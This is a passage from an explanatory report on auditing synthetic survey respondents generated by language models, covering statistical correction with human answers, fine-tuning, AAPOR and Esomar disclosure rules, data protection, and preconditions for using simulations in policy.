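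*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), written for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, gives four criteria for evaluating a model: whether it addresses the intended task (validity), does it well (performance), gives similar results when prompts or models vary (sensitivity), and gives consistent results when the same run is repeated (reliability). Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues also advise against relying solely on language models to evaluate the work of language models, and would require researchers to disclose the number of human respondents and how they validated the results. A reader interested in subgroups would need the number of human respondents in every group.

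### From old questions to new ones

Every check so far uses questions that people have already answered, but synthetic respondents are usually used to answer new ones. Rothschild and colleagues warn against assuming that good performance in one use will carry over to another.

An audit result for one set of questions may not carry over to another, even within a single survey. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues found that several models put age and education groups in roughly the right order on general attitudes to AI. The same models had particular trouble with attitudes to specific uses of AI at work, although the topic, respondents and profiles were the same. An auditor who tested only the general questions would probably have expected good results on the specific ones.

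Wang and colleagues gave their models earlier answers from the same survey, on closely related subjects. They suggest that new questions from a later survey may be harder, because those answers may be less informative about the person and the model may depend even more on the label. They warn that their audit could become a "checkbox" that people complete without considering this problem.

Auditors can measure part of the problem by holding out whole topics. For example, they can choose the prompt and model using questions about taxes and immigration, then test them on health care. If the model often fails on health care for groups where it passed on the first topics, passing is weak evidence of accuracy on a new topic. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) similarly tests models on survey questions they have not been given. A stronger test would record the model's predictions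 before a panel answers the new questions.

The most direct check is to ask some people the new question. About 100 answers per group would usually reveal errors as large as those for B and C, but not errors of 5 points. If that is impossible, the researcher can report how accurate the model was on the most similar old questions but can't give a margin of error for the new one.

A passing result also applies only to the model version tested. Companies update their models and sometimes withdraw old ones, and Rothschild and colleagues caution that past performance may not continue. The auditor should record the exact version and rerun the same questions and personas when the version changes.

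This rerun needs no new human answers. If the old version estimated support in group C at 46% and the new one estimates it at 52%, the estimate has moved by 6 points, however uncertain the human figure is. Measured against the original 400 human answers, the error has grown from about 16 points to about 22.

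## What to do when a group fails the audit

In the worked audit, the synthetic answers understated support in group B by 15 points and overstated it in group C by 16. A researcher with this result can correct the estimates with human answers, retrain the model on survey data, make a narrower claim, or stop using the model for those groups. Reweighting doesn't help, because it changes how much each group counts but not the synthetic answers within the group. Song and Hong cite a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic bias.

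### Correcting a group with human answers

When a group fails the audit, the correction for a new question has to come from people who answer that question, because the model's error can change between questions. Subtracting the 16-point error that the audit found for group C turns the model's 46% into 30%, but the researcher already had that answer. On a new question, the model may be 10 points too low for C instead of 16 too high.

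*Prediction-powered inference* combines a few such answers with many synthetic ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in a 2023 paper of the same name, for any situation where predictions are plentiful and real measurements are scarce. For one group, it works like this:

1. Interview *n* randomly chosen members of the group.
2. Build a persona from each person's profile and have the model answer the same question.
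3. Generate answers from *N* more personas with the same mix of profiles as the group.
4. Take the average answer of the extra personas, and add the average human-minus-synthetic error among the *n* pairs.

In symbols, the estimate is

S̄ + (1/*n*) Σ (*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ)

where S̄ is the average of the *N* extra synthetic answers, *h*ᵢ is a person's answer and *s*ᵢ is the answer of that person's synthetic counterpart. A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. Suppose the researcher interviews 100 members of group C. Thirty of them say yes, as do 47 of their synthetic counterparts and 46% of 10,000 extra personas. The corrected estimate is 46 + (30 − 47), or 29%.

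The model's average error for the group is in both synthetic averages, so it cancels out, however large it is. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the model is useless. Its precision is another matter:

variance = σₛ²/*N* + (σₕ² + σₛ² − 2ρσₕσₛ)/*n*

Here σₕ and σₛ are the standard deviations of the human and synthetic answers, and ρ is the correlation between people's answers and those of their synthetic counterparts. Extra personas cost little, so *N* can be large enough to bring the first term close to zero.

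An estimate from interviews alone has a variance of σₕ²/*n*. If human and synthetic answers are equally spread out, the corrected estimate has a smaller variance only when ρ is above 0.5. Suchecki and Florès found a correlation of 0.28 for the better of their two models. At that value, the corrected estimate has 1.44 times the variance of the interview-only estimate, so the researcher would do better to ignore the model.

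A weighted version avoids this problem. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic described it in *PPI++* (2023). The estimate becomes

h̄ + *c* (S̄ − s̄)

where h̄ and s̄ are the average human and synthetic answers among the *n* pairs. Setting *c* to 0 ignores the model, and setting it to 1 gives the earlier formula. When *N* is very large, the best value and the resulting variance are

*c* = ρσₕ/σₛ  and  variance = (1 − ρ²) σₕ²/*n*

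With a correlation of 0.28, ρ² is 0.078, so the best weighting cuts the variance by about 8%. A hundred interviews then do the work of 100/0.922, or about 108. These are the results for group C, where real support is 30%:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 synthetic answers | 46% | ±1.0 points, but 16 points too high |
| 100 interviews | 30% | ±9.0 points |
| Interviews and synthetic answers, unweighted | 29% | ±11.3 points |
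| Interviews and synthetic answers, best weighting | 29.7% | ±8.6 points |

The correction makes the estimate valid but saves very few interviews. For a 5-point margin of error in an evenly split group, the researcher would need about 355 instead of 385.

Each group also needs its own interviews. In the three-group example, the average error across the whole population is zero, so a single correction for everyone would leave C at 46% and B at 45%. With 100 interviews in each of B and C, the corrected difference between them has a margin of error of about 12.6 points, which is small enough to show that B is much more supportive than C. The interviews alone would also be enough to show this, with a margin of 13.1 points.

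The interviews used to correct a model's answers for a group have to represent that group. Courtney Kennedy, who oversees survey methods at Pew, explains in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* that polls of people who sign themselves up can match better polls on a question like presidential approval among all adults, but have produced erroneous data for young adults. Correcting a model's answers for young adults with such a poll may only replace the model's error with the poll's.

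Adding synthetic respondents to a human sample doesn't correct the error either. If a company combines 100 human interviews in group C with 900 synthetic answers, it will report an average of 44.4% from what looks like a sample of 1,000 people. FiftyPlusOne noted in spring 2026 that the survey company Qualtrics had begun letting clients combine human and synthetic panels on one platform.

### When mixed designs save more

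Researchers call a study that plans for both human and synthetic answers a *mixed-subjects design*. Rothschild and colleagues consider it ideal to include some human respondents whenever synthetic ones would otherwise replace people. They say a team can either check the model against people first and generate the full synthetic sample only if the match is acceptable, or simulate first and check afterwards. Checking first is safer for a group that has already failed an audit, because the team doesn't yet have a finished result to defend.

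The saving depends almost entirely on the correlation:

| Correlation with people's answers | Reduction in variance | What 100 interviews are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4% | 104 |
| 0.28 | 8% | 108 |
| 0.44 | 19% | 124 |
| 0.64 | 41% | 169 |

Suchecki and Florès got a correlation of 0.44 from an ordinary regression on the same attributes. The correction accepts predictions from any source, so a regression could replace the language model and save more. But their regression was fitted to thousands of answers to the same question, and one fitted to 100 interviews would do worse. Park and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.64 for simulations based on long interviews. If that correlation held for a new question within a single group, the saving would be substantial, but researchers would first have to interview each person for two hours.

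The relevant correlation between simulated and real answers is the one within the group. A model can have a high correlation across the whole sample just by predicting that Democrats and Republicans disagree, which doesn't help predict how Republicans differ from one another.

Published results are mostly modest. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), Krsteski, Russo and colleagues used two panel surveys on nutrition, politics and economics. Synthetic answers alone had biases of 24% to 86%. Correcting them with human answers reduced the bias to below 5% and raised the effective sample size by up to 14%. By the formula above, a 14% gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35.

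*Large Language Models for Market Research* (Mengxin Wang, Dennis Zhang and Heng Zhang, 2024) reports a much larger figure for tasks in which people choose between products with different features. Its method uses a set of human choices to learn how synthetic choices relate to real ones. In a study of COVID-19 vaccine preferences, the method saved 24.9% to 79.8% of the data, while simply adding the synthetic choices to the human ones saved nothing. Mixed designs can therefore be worthwhile, but these savings concern preferences in the population as a whole, and a small group would have far fewer human choices to learn from.

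### Retraining the model on survey answers

A team can also *fine-tune* the model, which means continuing its training on real survey answers. Unlike the correction, fine-tuning could improve answers to questions that nobody has asked yet.

The best evidence on subgroups comes from *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions* (2025), by Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues. They trained models to predict how particular groups' answers split across the options, using 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs that each match a group with its answers. Fine-tuning cut the gap between predicted and human answers by up to 46% compared with other methods, and the improvement carried over to surveys and groups not in the training data.

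A 46% reduction in error, which was the best case, is a large improvement but may not be enough to pass an audit. If it applied in full to group C, the 16-point error would fall to about 9 points, still outside a 5-point tolerance.

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. On studies left out of the training data, predictions were 26% closer to the distribution of human answers than before fine-tuning. A measure of bias between demographic groups fell by 10.6%. Because the two figures use different scales, they can't establish whether fine-tuning improves predictions less for individual groups than for the whole sample, but they are a good reason to audit each group again after retraining. Fine-tuning also helped in the test of draft survey questions described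 earlier.

When a group fails an audit because little data about it exists, the errors are also the hardest to correct with further training, since there are few survey answers to train on. Attitudes also change, so a model trained on answers from 2020 may reproduce outdated opinions.

When human answers to the new question are available, it is usually better to use them for correction than for fine-tuning. Krsteski and colleagues compared ways of dividing a fixed number of human answers between the two methods, and estimates were far more accurate when most of the answers went to correction. Fine-tuning makes more sense with archives of old surveys, which can't be used to correct estimates for a new question.

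### Making a narrower claim

A researcher who can't afford interviews can still report the results that passed, which in the worked audit is the total for this population. The audit was inconclusive for group A, so its 52% needs the same caution as an untested result. The total holds only for populations with a similar mix of groups, and would be wrong in a region where group C is half the population.

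If a report leaves out a group's results, it should explain why. When a table omits B and C, it looks as if nobody had asked about them. From a line such as "not reported: synthetic answers were 15 points too low in a test with 400 people", readers can learn that the group was tested and how large the error was. Merging groups is worse, because their errors can partly cancel out. If the researcher combines B and C into "other groups", real support is 50% and synthetic support is 45.3%, so two large errors are reduced to a tolerable-looking 4.7 points.

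Leaving a failed group out of the results works less well in a simulation of interacting agents, because that group's agents still influence the others.

### What professional rules require

AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) has the clearest rules. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) is the main professional body for US pollsters, and its members amended the code in June 2026. The code now defines participants as human beings and requires studies to identify any AI-generated cases. Under the code, researchers should not use "poll", "survey" or similar words for data created by AI. If a sample mixes people and synthetic cases, the description must state clearly that not all participants were human.

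Researchers must also disclose how they generated the synthetic answers, how many human responses they have, and at which steps someone validated the AI's output. The revisions listed in AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026) cover the number of human responses and a general statement of limitations, including those of AI tools.

Under these rules, Heartland Forward could not have called its simulated results a "Maternal Health Poll". Axios reported the results without mentioning the simulation, and an accurate label might have prevented that.

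The disclosure rules are weaker for subgroups. Researchers have to provide the number of people behind each subgroup estimate only if someone asks, and they then have 30 days to do so. They can also state that validation details are unknown, and they don't have to publish the error for each group. A synthetic study could therefore meet the rules without telling readers about a 16-point error in group C.

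Other parts of the code do apply to a researcher who knows about that error. Members promise not to knowingly choose methods that yield misleading conclusions, and they promise to correct errors that could affect how people interpret their results. If an audit exposes a failure after publication, the correction should appear in a forum as similar as possible to the original.

Rothschild and colleagues drafted these disclosure requirements and offer a sample statement for a study with 500 synthetic responses. In it, the research team describes how and when it generated the responses, refers readers to earlier validation work, and states that no margin of error is possible. The task force advises against reporting the number of AI runs, because readers can learn little from it about bias or data quality. It also recommends a longer list of disclosures, including the model version, prompts,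 settings, fine-tuning data and known biases, and urges journals to require them for publication. An audit's results for each group would fit under known biases.

Esomar and the International Chamber of Commerce publish a separate code for market research. According to Daily Research News Online, the 2025 edition defines synthetic data and synthetic personas, binds all Esomar members and is endorsed by more than 60 associations. Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026* explains that Article 7 requires researchers to disclose blind spots, gaps and the role of AI, and Article 9 requires them to tell the public when published research used synthetic data. A group that failed an audit is a blind spot, so Article 7 would require researchers to disclose it. The ICC applies the code to clients as well as researchers, so a company that commissions synthetic research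 has duties too.

Esomar also has guidance on AI and synthetic data, which is meant to help buyers understand validation, limitations and ethical use, according to Research World's *World Standards Day 2025* (2025). Its *20 Questions to Help Buyers of AI-Based Services* covers potential biases, data security and human oversight, according to the survey-software company Voxco. A general question about bias tends to get a general answer, so a buyer who plans to compare groups should ask for the error in each group, the questions used to measure it and the number of people it is based on.

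### Religion and ethnicity in a prompt

Researchers might try to improve results for a failing group by adding more personal details to the prompt. This raises no privacy issue if the persona is invented, but if the details come from a real person's record, the researcher is putting that person's data to a new use.

European data protection law limits personal data to what is necessary for a purpose (*data minimization*). Organizations also need a specific legal basis, such as explicit consent or certain kinds of research with safeguards, to process sensitive data such as religion, ethnic origin, political opinions and health. The details for research are still under discussion. In June 2026, the industry bodies EFAMRO and Esomar (2026) responded to the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on scientific research. They welcomed the effort to clarify the rules and pointed to the industry's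 self-regulation.

Wang and colleagues turned the principle into a test. A person's record is necessary for an estimate only if the estimate is better with it than with no profile or with any profile that describes someone else. By this standard, the record is hardly necessary for predicting one person's answers or estimating a population's opinions, where a census record or invented persona gave the open-weight models most of the same benefit. Only comparisons between groups needed the person's own record.

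This is a weak justification for including religion and ethnicity, because the models' comparisons were least accurate on those attributes. Respondents would be disclosing their most protected information in return for some of the worst estimates of their views. If a comparison fails the audit even with religion in the prompt, it is hard to argue that including religion was necessary.

A researcher can also leave an attribute out of the prompt and still use it to sort the answers afterwards. Wang and colleagues point out that Pew needed to know its panelists' party to compare its digital twins by party, but did not necessarily have to give the model that information. Leaving an attribute out does reduce accuracy somewhat, since models reproduced fewer of the differences between religious groups when the prompt did not include religion.

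A researcher who uses an outside company's model gives that company the record. Rothschild and colleagues warn especially about consumer versions of AI products, which may keep or train on what users enter. Running an open model locally avoids sharing the record, but makes the researcher responsible for security.

### Not using the tool

*How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026) states that Pew does not create or model synthetic public opinion and never exposes respondents' identifying information to open, public AI tools. Pew does use AI for tasks such as writing code and sorting open-ended answers into categories, and it describes any significant use in a report's methodology.

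As an experiment, Pew built the digital twins that Smith reported on. The twins' errors support the policy, but the policy doesn't depend on them. In the interview, Kennedy accepts that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, but argues that the point of polling is still to ask real people. Someone who shares this view doesn't need an audit. For everyone else, the case for stopping is strongest when a failed group is central to the decision, interviews are impossible and the decision is hard to reverse.

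### Preconditions for use in policy

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, April 2026) proposes stricter conditions for governments. It starts from two dangers: a simulation can be wrong, or it can be accurate and help someone do harm. An audit protects people only from the first. For example, an accurate model of how immigrants respond to policy could improve health care and housing support, but it could also help a hostile government plan deportations.

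They propose three preconditions:

- **Do not treat simulations of marginalized groups as neutral technical results.** Such a simulation should have no significant role in a decision unless its developers have checked it against experiences the community itself reports, gathered calibration data with the community's participation, and disclosed which differences within the group it cannot capture. Otherwise, they should limit it to populations they can validate, and the policy record should prominently say whom it excludes.
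- **Do not simulate people without their participation.** Members of the group should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model. Before the results inform a recommendation, they should receive them in plain language and have a formal chance to contest them.
- **Do not simulate without accountability.** The record should name whoever made each important choice. The organization that commissions a simulation should not control its validation, and people affected by it need a way to challenge its use.

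The first condition addresses the risk that people will keep using an estimate after its caveats have been lost. Once a figure enters an official record, later analysts may treat it as an established baseline and calibrate new models to it. The third condition matters because US discrimination law generally requires a decision that can be traced to an identifiable actor, and a simulation can make it unclear who decided which groups to separate or which outcomes to count. Luo and colleagues also want developers to publish and update reports on how they built and validated each simulation and how others have used it. They expect governments to adopt simulations slowly, which leaves time to establish such norms.

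There is a serious case against making all of this compulsory. Anthis, Liu and colleagues argue in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) that the technical problems are tractable and that simulations can already be used for pilot and exploratory studies. If officials had to arrange co-design before exploring an idea, the cheapest and least risky uses would take about as long as a full consultation. Large agencies could manage that, but a small town probably could not, and its officials might fall back on their own unaudited guesses about the group.

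Excluding groups that lack validation could also hurt them. An evacuation plan based only on residents whom the model simulates well may fail disabled residents, even if the record notes their exclusion. The planners would need to consult disabled people directly, which the preconditions are meant to encourage but cannot guarantee.

The standard of proof is debatable too. Luo and colleagues would count any divergence between a simulation and a community's own reports as a failure of the model. But people often misjudge what they will do, and those who attend a consultation may not be typical of their group. Luo and colleagues also argue that simulations of marginalized people can't be checked against an independent truth, because historical data reflect past discrimination. That is a strong objection to using arrest or benefit records, but a much weaker one to using data on opinions, since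 a researcher can ask a random sample of the group what they think today.

The accountability requirements are the easiest to defend for every official use, because naming the people responsible and publishing the validation takes little work. Participation takes more, so it makes sense to require more of it as the possible harm grows. A health department that uses a simulation to choose questions for a survey of low-income workers will still hear from those workers when they answer the survey. If it uses the same simulation to decide which of their clinics to close, the workers may have no chance to object unless participation is required.
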